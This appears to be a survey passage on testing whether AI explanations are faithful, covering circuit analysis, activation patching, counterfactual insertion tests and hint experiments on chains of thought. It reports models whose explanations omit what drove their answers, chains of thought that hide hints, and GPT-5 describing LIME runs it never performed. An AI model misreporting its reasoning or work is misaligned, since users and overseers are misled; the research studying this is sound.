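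The totals count some explanations that hardly disagree. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, two of the four successful formulas can use the same two neurons and differ only in which value counts as 1. Other conflicts are real but may result from the choice of vocabulary. One neuron in that network acts as a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) if the cut-off between 0 and 1 is at −0.003, and as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) if it is at 0.321. The neuron's value evidently falls as more inputs are 1, which would be a better description than either gate, but the search allowed only gates.

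However, Méloux and colleagues left out many circuits in the larger networks because there were too many to check, so those totals are also lower bounds. They found the same problem in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where 3,209 circuits passed. These networks are all far smaller than language models. They accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

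### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

A more general result concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the activations has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the variables. Information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with a reversible function called the alignment map. They usually restrict this map to linear functions, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be linear.

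Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that insert values some input could have produced, and it has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
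3. From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The first two conditions suggest why the result is possible. If every input produces a distinct activation, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that assigns each activation the value the algorithm would have at that point. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

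They therefore also tried to learn such maps on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not apply to them. Of the fully trained models, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but they could also map the algorithm onto the smaller ones with lower accuracy.

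The maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This suggests testing maps on unfamiliar names as a practical check, since a map that works only for familiar names has probably memorised something about them. The experiments still show that a perfect score can come largely from the map. The same concern applies to any powerful explainer, such as an activation verbalizer.

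### Restricting the explanations or accepting several

One reply is to restrict the class of explanations. The results for linear maps partly support this. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and its accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely than the most complex map's did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, though they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

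Simplicity does not always single out an explanation either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, it left more than one candidate, and they doubt that a researcher should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more node. Any restriction on which explanations are allowed is also an assumption about the model. If only linear maps are allowed, the result is "the best linear explanation", and readers need to know this.

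The other reply is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a model may not need to choose between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of an arbitrary one.

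A set of 45,543 explanations is not much use to a reader, but what they all have in common is useful. The evidence supports only what is true in every case compatible with it. In the logic circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all passed the sufficiency test, which establishes that at least one of A and B carries the input to the output, but not that A produces the output.

Richer interventions can shrink the set, as forcing $A$ did in the logic circuit. They work less reliably in a large network, where backup routes may activate only in some contexts and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. Two incompatible explanations can also both get perfect interchange scores.

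### When there is one faithful explanation

Whether there is a single faithful explanation depends on the claim. "Replacing Spielberg's name with an unknown director's changes this answer to 'negative'" is a narrow claim about process that is either true or false. "The classifier recognises the director and then looks up his reputation" is broader, and several incompatible accounts of the same kind might pass every available test. A claim about what an activation carries falls between the two, because the answer can depend on how powerful a probe the researcher allows.

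Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness on a scale. This helps when every explanation is somewhat wrong, but it can't separate the XOR explanations, which tied for the top score on the scale used to grade them. Researchers facing such a tie will probably publish the explanation they find easiest to follow, and so choose by plausibility even though the test measured faithfulness. To prevent this, they have to fix the claim, the permitted explanations and the interventions before they see which explanation reads best.

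## Testing an explanation by removing or changing what it names

If an explanation claims that certain words produced an answer, a researcher can remove those words and run the model again. Researchers can do the same with activations. This is the most direct test of a claim about how the model reached its answer, because the result depends on the model and not on how well the explanation reads.

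### Removing the highlight, or everything else

Researchers usually score a highlight with two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the answer the model gave and $h$ the highlighted words. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the whole input and record $p(y \mid x)$, the probability it gives to its answer.
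2. Delete the highlighted words, run the model again and record the probability of the same answer.
3. Run the model on the highlighted words alone and record the probability once more.
4. Subtract:

$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus h)$

$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid h)$

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the answer depends on the words it marks. Its sufficiency score should be close to zero, because those words alone should produce nearly the same answer. The name is confusing because a low score means the highlight is sufficient.

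Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for "Spielberg's new film is warm and beautifully shot". With invented numbers, two highlights might score as follows:

| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg's" | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "warm", "beautifully" | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

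Deleting the words of praise hardly changes the output, even though most readers would find them a more convincing explanation than the name. The name scores better on both measures. Neither measure requires the correct label, because $y$ is whatever the model answered.

The two measures can also diverge. In "not a dull moment", deleting "not" might reverse the answer, but "not" alone would be unlikely to produce "positive". Both measures also depend on the highlight's length. A highlight that covers the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency score and usually a high comprehensiveness score, but explains nothing. A fair comparison therefore uses highlights of equal length and includes randomly chosen words as a baseline.

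### Patching activations

Deleting words doesn't show where in the network they had their effect. For this, researchers use activation patching, also called causal tracing. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original input, and the researcher saves its activations.
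2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the words of interest so that the answer changes, for example by replacing Spielberg with an unknown director.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The gain in probability from the corrupted run to the patched run is the indirect effect of that activation:

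$\text{indirect effect} = p_{\text{patched}}(y) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(y)$

Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.30 in the corrupted run and 0.75 in the patched run. Changing the name lowered the probability by 0.60, and restoring a single activation recovered 0.45 of that, so the activation can pass on most of the name's influence. Repeating the patched run for every token and layer shows where the influence travels. The researcher can skip tokens before the changed word, because these models process text from left to right and the activations there are the same in the clean and corrupted runs.

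Patching can also test a description of an activation. If an activation verbalizer returns "praise for the film's warmth", the researcher can corrupt only the praise in the input and then restore the activation. If restoring it doesn't change the output, the description doesn't explain the output.

### Scoring written explanations

Yeo and colleagues used patching to score models' written explanations of their answers. They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. Each model answered a question and then explained its answer. The researchers mapped which activations influenced the answer and which influenced the words of the explanation. Their score, causal faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if the patterns match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

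Yeo and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three datasets and averaged the scores over three random seeds. For two of the datasets, GPT-4o rated the explanations' plausibility on six criteria, such as clarity and sufficient detail. Plausibility and causal faithfulness were positively correlated on both datasets, more strongly on ComVE, which is about statements that violate common sense. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small.

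If the correlation held generally, choosing plausible explanations would be less risky than the argument for separating plausibility from faithfulness suggests. But the analysis seems to compare whole models, and the instruction-tuned ones are high on both scales. A more capable model may write more convincing explanations and also get a higher causal score, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which of its explanations to trust. The instruction-tuned models scored higher than their untuned counterparts in all nine comparisons, but the untuned models also had a different prompt, with three worked examples. One of the six questions GPT-4o answered was whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could judge only from the text.

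A bigger problem is that the causal score is high when the same activations influence the answer and the explanation, whatever the explanation says. If Spielberg's name makes a model answer "positive" and also makes it write "because the film is warm", the two maps could match closely even though the explanation doesn't mention the name.

One of Yeo and colleagues' examples shows how little an explanation's wording matters. The input describes two girls in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether we can infer that the curtains are red. One explanation for the correct answer, "no", was that the sentence gives no information about the curtains' colour. This is false, but it scored 0.74, while a rambling explanation that did mention the blue curtains scored 0.14.

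### Unnatural inputs

Deleting "warm" and "beautifully" from the Spielberg review leaves "Spielberg's new film is and shot". If the probability of "positive" falls, it may be because such text was rare in the model's training data. This can be checked by deleting the same number of random words. A similar drop suggests that the damage to the sentence is responsible.

Another sign is that the model becomes unsure instead of changing its answer. Yeo and colleagues observed this in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on ComVE. When they added random noise to the numbers that represent the words, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities. When they replaced words to make an illogical statement logical, the probabilities switched as they should. They therefore recommend replacing words rather than adding noise.

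They make a similar objection to SHAP, a method that estimates a word's importance from its average contribution over many combinations of the other words. Most of these combinations are fragments that nobody would write. When the researchers changed a few words and the model's answer changed with them, SHAP rated the changed words above the rest in only 12% of the cases with the altered statement, while activation patching did so in nearly 95%. But this comparison favours patching, because the clean and corrupted runs differ at the input layer only at the changed words, so patching any other word there has no effect.

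Replacement has its own difficulties. The new words must have as many tokens as the old ones, and Yeo and colleagues edited the key words by hand. The choice of replacement also changes what the test measures. Replacing "warm" with "cold" tests whether the model responds to the opposite of praise, while replacing it with "long" tests whether the praise is necessary for the model's output at all. Palikhe and colleagues note the same problem with SHAP, where it is unclear what should replace a removed word.

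### Causes with a backup

When an answer is overdetermined, deleting one of its causes changes little. If a review contains both "Spielberg" and "masterpiece", and either is enough for the model to answer "positive", each word has low comprehensiveness. Each word also has a good sufficiency score, because the model still answers "positive" when it sees only that word. This combination suggests overdetermination, and deleting both words together reveals their effect.

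The same thing happens inside a network. The table compares the small logic circuit, where either $A$ or $B$ is enough to make the output 1, with one that needs both. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0.

| Test | Output if either part is enough | Output if both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with $A$ switched off | 1 (no effect) | 0 (effect) |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
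| Corrupted run with $A$ restored | 1 (effect) | 0 (no effect) |

Switching off $A$ has no effect if a backup takes over, and restoring $A$ alone has no effect if the output also needs another part. A researcher who runs both tests will find $A$ in either circuit. But real networks can have more than two routes, and then both tests can miss a part. For example, if the output needs any two of three parts, switching off or restoring just one has no effect. Finding such a part requires changing several parts at once.

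### Metrics that contradict each other

Researchers who test the same explanations may disagree about which are faithful. Yeo and colleagues scored their models with their own measure, causal faithfulness, and with CC-SHAP. Both compare the causes of the answer and the explanation in much the same way, but CC-SHAP uses SHAP instead of patching. For the smallest untuned Gemma model on ComVE, CC-SHAP gave 0.82 and causal faithfulness gave −0.06, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

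Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, measured disagreement between two faithfulness metrics on individual explanations. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) wrote the explanations for six datasets, and each metric labeled every explanation faithful or unfaithful.

- The LExT score averages three tests. One checks whether the explanation can answer questions generated from it. Another checks whether the model changes its answer when it reads a version rewritten to support a different one. The last checks whether the model reports a lack of information once important words are missing.
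- The edit test has the model change its explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer. The model then answers the question again with the edited explanation in front of it, and the original counts as faithful if the answer switches as intended.

On ECQA, a set of 310 common-sense questions, the metrics disagreed on an average of 48% of the explanations across the four models, ranging from 36% for Mistral to 54% for Llama 70B. Over all six datasets, the average was 50%, the rate expected from two coin flips.

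The figure depends partly on how Dhaini and colleagues turned the LExT score into a yes-or-no label. They counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its model and dataset, which should select about a quarter of the explanations. But for Llama 70B on ECQA, 131 of the 310 explanations (42%) counted as faithful under LExT and unfaithful under the edit test, so many scores must have tied at the cut-off.

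The edit test was also stricter than LExT. On average, 104 ECQA explanations passed only LExT and 46 passed only the edit test. This difference of 58 explanations accounts for about 19 of the 48 percentage points of disagreement, which would remain even if both metrics ranked the explanations in the same order. Strictness alone can't explain the other 29 or so.

The disagreement matters when someone uses a metric to choose explanations. Dhaini and colleagues put six worked examples with explanations into each prompt and measured how well the models then answered other questions. For Mistral on grade-school mathematics, choosing the explanations with the highest LExT scores lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points compared with choosing at random, while choosing them by the edit test lowered it by about 40 points. This shows that the two metrics select very different explanations. It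 doesn't show which metric is better, because explanations that help a model answer are not necessarily faithful.

Dhaini and colleagues advise treating the disagreement as measurement uncertainty and reporting it. I would also doubt both labels, because both metrics mostly test how a model responds to an explanation it is given. A model that follows whatever text it is given could pass the edit test with an explanation that had nothing to do with its original answer. To find out which metric is right, researchers need cases where they already know the cause, such as models with planted facts.

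### Counting the runs

Checking a given highlight takes three runs of the model, but finding the important words takes many more. The table gives the number of altered runs for an input of 1,000 tokens, treating each token as a word. The last row assumes a model with 50 layers.

| What the researcher changes | Altered runs |
|---|---|
| Each word by itself | 1,000 |
| Each pair of words | 499,500 |
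| Each group of three words | 166,167,000 |
| Each activation by itself | 50,000 |

A 1,000-word input has $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2$ pairs of words. Pairs matter because one word can back up another and because words often work together. Sun gives the example of a model that checks a claim against evidence. The name "Rodney" in the claim supports the verdict partly because the same name appears in the evidence, and a separate score for each word can't capture this. An exact SHAP calculation considers all $2^{1000}$ combinations of words, so in practice researchers sample them.

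If a model costs $1 per million input tokens, removing every word in turn would cost about $1 for one answer, and removing every pair of words would cost about $500. Removing every pair for a sample of 1,000 answers would cost $500,000, while checking 1,000 highlights that another method has already produced would cost about $2. The expense is a good reason not to search for every explanation this way, but testing a sample of finished highlights is cheap enough to do.

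### Using self-explanations to narrow the search

Self-explanations take less compute than searches by intervention, so they could be used to choose which words to test. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tried this on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, two camera listings might be identical except that one has "D850" where the other has "D750".

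The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model gave an answer and an importance score for every word, or for every field such as "Model" or "Sensor". The researchers compared these scores with those from two post-hoc methods, which run the model on many altered inputs to explain an answer it has already given. LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records, and CERTA copies values from other records until the answer changes.

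To test the scores, they removed the top 10% of words or fields, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they measured the model's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, and then they calculated the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because removing the words that matter should quickly lower the model's score. The area was between 0.13 and 0.32 for self-explanations and mostly below 0.1 for post-hoc methods. Self-explanations also depended on the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the correlation between the rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5.

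Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. GPT-5 most often answered that it had run LIME, and it gave the correct formulas. But LIME requires running the model on many altered inputs, and several of GPT-5's responses described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the post-hoc methods, because they find important words by altering the input and are then graded the same way. F1 is also scored against the correct answers, so when a model is wrong, removing the true cause of its mistake can raise F1 and make a faithful explanation look worse. Even so, the self-explanations could also have included the words whose removal would matter, and they did so less often.

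The proposed hybrid, Ellmer, works as follows:

1. Ask the model for self-explanations with three different prompts.
2. Take the highest-scoring words from each and keep the ones that appear most often, starting with five words.
3. If their scores add up to too little, extend the list.
4. Run a post-hoc method that alters only the words on the list.

With five words, testing every possible combination takes only 32 runs. Ellmer scored close to the full methods, with an average difference of 0.01 from CERTA on the removal test, but the full methods kept a small, statistically significant advantage. Teofili and colleagues report a saving of up to tenfold in their summary, but ten- to a hundredfold in their results.

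Ellmer uses the self-explanation only to decide what to test, so a convincing but irrelevant word on the list does little harm. An omission is more serious, because if a model's explanation of its reviews leaves out "Spielberg", the search will find the best explanation among words that hardly matter. Running the model once more, on the listed words alone, can reveal the omission, which the self-reported scores in step 3 can't do. In the Spielberg example, "warm" and "beautifully" alone gave a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.90, a sign that something is missing from the list.

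## Testing what models say about their own reasons, from small models to large

A model's explanation of its own answer can leave out something that influenced the answer and still look complete. To find such omissions, researchers can add something to the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. Most of these tests use only the text that a model writes, so outsiders can run them on models whose weights and activations are private.

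### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran it on 75 models, in these steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb.
3. The model answers and explains the altered question without seeing the original.
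4. If the answer has changed, the researchers look for the inserted word in the new explanation. If the word is missing, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. Asked whether the man was outdoors, it gave "maybe" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave "definitely" a probability of 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation is plausible but can't account for the change, because the man was sweeping the ground in the original text too.

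The score is the share of inserted words that changed the answer and that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the inserted word will always be in it. Siegel and colleagues proved that this works even for a model that picks its answers at random. The test is easy to game because mentioning words that made no difference doesn't lower the score.

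### Correlating mentions with effects

The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) also counts the words that made no difference. It measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes). Inserting "greyish" lowered the probability of "maybe" by 93.7 percentage points and raised that of "definitely" by 93.6, so the distance is about 0.94. The CCT is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if not).

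Companies don't always reveal their models' probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues propose a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. Suppose researchers make 100 insertions, with these invented results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer changed** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Answer stayed the same** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
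| **Total** | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables. To calculate it, multiply the two cells where mention and effect agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$\phi = \dfrac{12 \times 56 - 8 \times 24}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 36 \times 64}} = \dfrac{480}{1920} = 0.25$

A phi of 1 would mean the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer. The original counterfactual test doesn't use the bottom row, so it would score this model 12 out of 20, or 0.6. A model that mentions words at random gets a phi of about 0, however many it mentions. If it mentions every word, phi is undefined, because there is no variation to correlate.

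Across all the models, datasets and prompts that Siegel and colleagues tried, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT, so ignoring the probabilities loses little information. The original test explained only 9%.

### Short and long explanations

The phi-CCT has a weakness of its own. In the worked example, the explanations mention 60% of the words that changed the answer and 30% of the others. Random words seldom change answers as often as that example assumes. On the common-sense dataset ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The table shows what this does to three invented sets of explanations:

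| Explanations | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Phi if 20% of insertions change the answer | Phi if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Long | 90% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Short | 30% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Every score falls, although the explanations are just as informative as before. The short explanations now score higher than the long ones, even though they leave out 70% of the words that mattered. When few insertions change the answer, nearly all the words an explanation could mention are irrelevant, so an explanation scores well mainly by leaving them out. Siegel and colleagues saw this in practice when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored higher on both the CCT and the phi-CCT after they asked it to be concise.

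Their other measure, F-AUROC, avoids the problem by considering explanations of several lengths together. The researchers ask a model for explanations that are "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", and also ask without specifying a length. For each setting, they plot the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention against the share of other words they mention. They add the points for mentioning nothing (0, 0) and mentioning everything (1, 1), draw the outer boundary of the points, and measure the area under it. Chance scores 0.5 and a perfect explainer scores 1.

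If the long and short explanations in the table came from one model, the area would be

$\dfrac{0.05 \times 0.3}{2} + \dfrac{0.35 \times (0.3 + 0.9)}{2} + \dfrac{0.6 \times (0.9 + 1)}{2} \approx 0.79$

This is the same whether 20% or 1.4% of insertions change the answer. A model gains nothing by repeating the input, since that only produces the point (1, 1), which every model gets automatically.

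### Results for 75 models

The 75 models came from 13 families. Thirty-four were pretrained models, which only continue text, and 41 had also learned to follow instructions. Siegel and colleagues give a range of 500 million to 72 billion parameters, though their list includes a Qwen model with 110 billion. They also tested seven proprietary models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. For each of three datasets (e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE), they used 20,000 insertions from the 5% that a language model rated most natural-sounding.

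Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC. All the measures rose with accuracy on the task, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely. Longer explanations can't account for this trend, because writing more only moves a model along its own curve. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had a better curve throughout, so they could mention more of the words that mattered without mentioning more of those that didn't.

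Training to follow instructions had a less clear effect. It let the researchers control the length of explanations, but at a given size it mostly moved models along the same curve. Pretrained models, which imitated explanations written by people, did better on e-SNLI, and instruction-tuned models did better on ECQA.

### What the trend implies for the largest models

These results are good evidence that larger models score higher on this kind of test. We can only guess whether the trend extends to the largest models of 2026, because Siegel and colleagues tested no models of comparable capability, and few if any of the models they tested had been trained to reason at length before answering.

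The choice of tasks may matter more than the size of the models. On common-sense questions, an accurate model probably answers for much the same reasons as a person would, so a plausible explanation will usually also be faithful. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A model might score well by writing what a person would say, without any access to how it reached its answer. Pretrained models did about as well by imitating human explanations, which fits this account.

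The test also has a selection effect, because it scores each model on the words that changed that model's own answers. A capable model should change its answer mostly when a word changes the meaning of the question, and any sensible explanation would mention such a word. A weaker model is more likely to change its answer because of an irrelevant word like "greyish", which few explanations would mention. Scores could therefore rise with model size because the answers become more sensible, even if models get no better at reporting their reasons.

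Researchers could test this with a control in which a different model is given the altered question and the original model's answer, and writes the explanation. The second model would have no information about how the original model worked, so if its explanations also scored higher when the original model was larger, plausibility would explain at least part of the trend.

Other limitations affect models of every size. The test inserts only adjectives and adverbs. It inserts them one at a time, so it misses causes when something else in the input would have the same effect. The researchers count an explanation as mentioning the inserted word if it contains that word or its stem, which excludes synonyms but includes explanations that call the word irrelevant. They tried using language models to catch such cases, but found that this might introduce other errors.

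### Changing whole concepts

Users may want to know, for instance, whether gender affected a hiring recommendation, but they seldom care about random adjectives. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

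Their measure of faithfulness compares two quantities for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when only that concept changes:

$\text{CE}(x, C) = \dfrac{1}{|C'|} \displaystyle\sum_{c' \in C'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$

Here $x$ is the question, $C'$ is the set of other values the concept $C$ could have, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the value changed from $c$ to $c'$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the model's answers $Y$ have the same probabilities for both questions and grows as the probabilities diverge. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in the question.

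GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed, and judged which concepts each explanation cited. The tested model answered every version 50 times. A question has only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that also draws on the other questions in the dataset.

One question described a rich man checking the oven temperature at a bake sale and a low-income man asking for help with measurements. It asked who was "generally incompetent".

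| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o scored −0.34 because its explanations always cited something that barely affected its answers and never cited the men's wealth, which affected them most. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although its explanations omitted wealth almost as consistently. Evidently, the correlation can be high even when explanations omit a major influence, as long as they cite some other influential concept.

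Matton and colleagues found that both models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question and said it was ambiguous. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, the models often named the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious, probably because of safety training, but they didn't mention this in their explanations. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, so that the man who asked for help was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to name him.

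Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 examples of each type of question. The table gives the average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the least capable of the three, scored highest on both. This seems to contradict the trend Siegel and colleagues found, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. The measure may also put stable models at a disadvantage. In one medical example, the largest effects on GPT-4o's answers were only about 0.04, and errors in estimating such small effects can hide any correlation with what the explanations cite.

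The individual omissions are more convincing than the ranking. In the same medical example, about a patient who had collapsed, Claude's answers depended most on her mental status when she arrived (an effect of 0.32), but none of its explanations gave this as a reason. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who read only the explanations would be wrong about which details had influenced the recommendation.

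### Chains of thought

Unlike other self-explanations, a chain of thought is written before the answer, so the model can use it to work the answer out. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model decided). A chain can be causally faithful and still leave out "Spielberg" if the answer depends on the name as well as on every written step.

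To test causal faithfulness, researchers edit or delete steps in a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a chain that contains the step "144 = 12 × 12" and concludes that the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answers 12 when the step is deleted, possibly because it has memorized the square root, which would be another case of a cause with a backup.

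Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of the model unless other evidence confirms it. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought present them as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Siegel, who also contributed to the most encouraging evidence on scale, is one of Barez's co-authors.

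One argument against treating a chain of thought as a faithful explanation is that a network does many things in parallel, whereas the chain describes a single sequence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its activations found that it combined an approximate sum with something like a lookup table. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools. Models also make mistakes in a chain of thought that don't affect the result. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change.

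The evidence shows that chains of thought can be misleading, but not that they usually are. Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning to be sound, which makes their standard stricter than faithfulness as the term is used here.

Writing the reasons first doesn't seem to make them more accurate, at least in models that process images. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the counterfactual tests by using an image editor to remove one object from a picture. Eight open models each used two methods, reasoning step by step before answering and answering first and then explaining. For chains of thought, the correlation between an object's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written after the answer, it was 0.30 and 0.26. The correlation was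 higher for explanations written after the answer in every model and on both datasets, and the difference remained in cases where both methods gave the same answer.

A likely reason is that a model that already knows its answer can pick out the objects relevant to it. It could do this even with no record of how it chose the answer, so the higher correlation doesn't necessarily show better self-knowledge. The study also prompted the models for visible reasoning rather than using the longer reasoning that some of them can produce by default.

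The same study shows how much a score can depend on its denominator. In its yes-or-no test, an explanation failed only if the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the object. The score was the share of all cases that didn't fail, and it ranged from 0.86 to 0.96. In the worked example with 100 insertions, the explanations didn't mention 8 of the 20 words that changed the answer, or 40%, but they would still score 0.92 because the formula divides by all 100 insertions.

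### Hints

Reasoning models are trained, mainly with reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before they answer. To test whether these chains reveal what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

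In a similar 2023 experiment with older models, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. This lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on some tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

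In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training to reason seems to have helped considerably. But DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time in the other study, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment with open reasoning models and graded the chains of thought with both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and an automatic pipeline.

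| Type of hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Consistency and sycophancy hints put social pressure on the model, while grader and unethical hints offer it an answer it could use only by breaking a rule. Results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, acknowledged only 16.7% of consistency hints.

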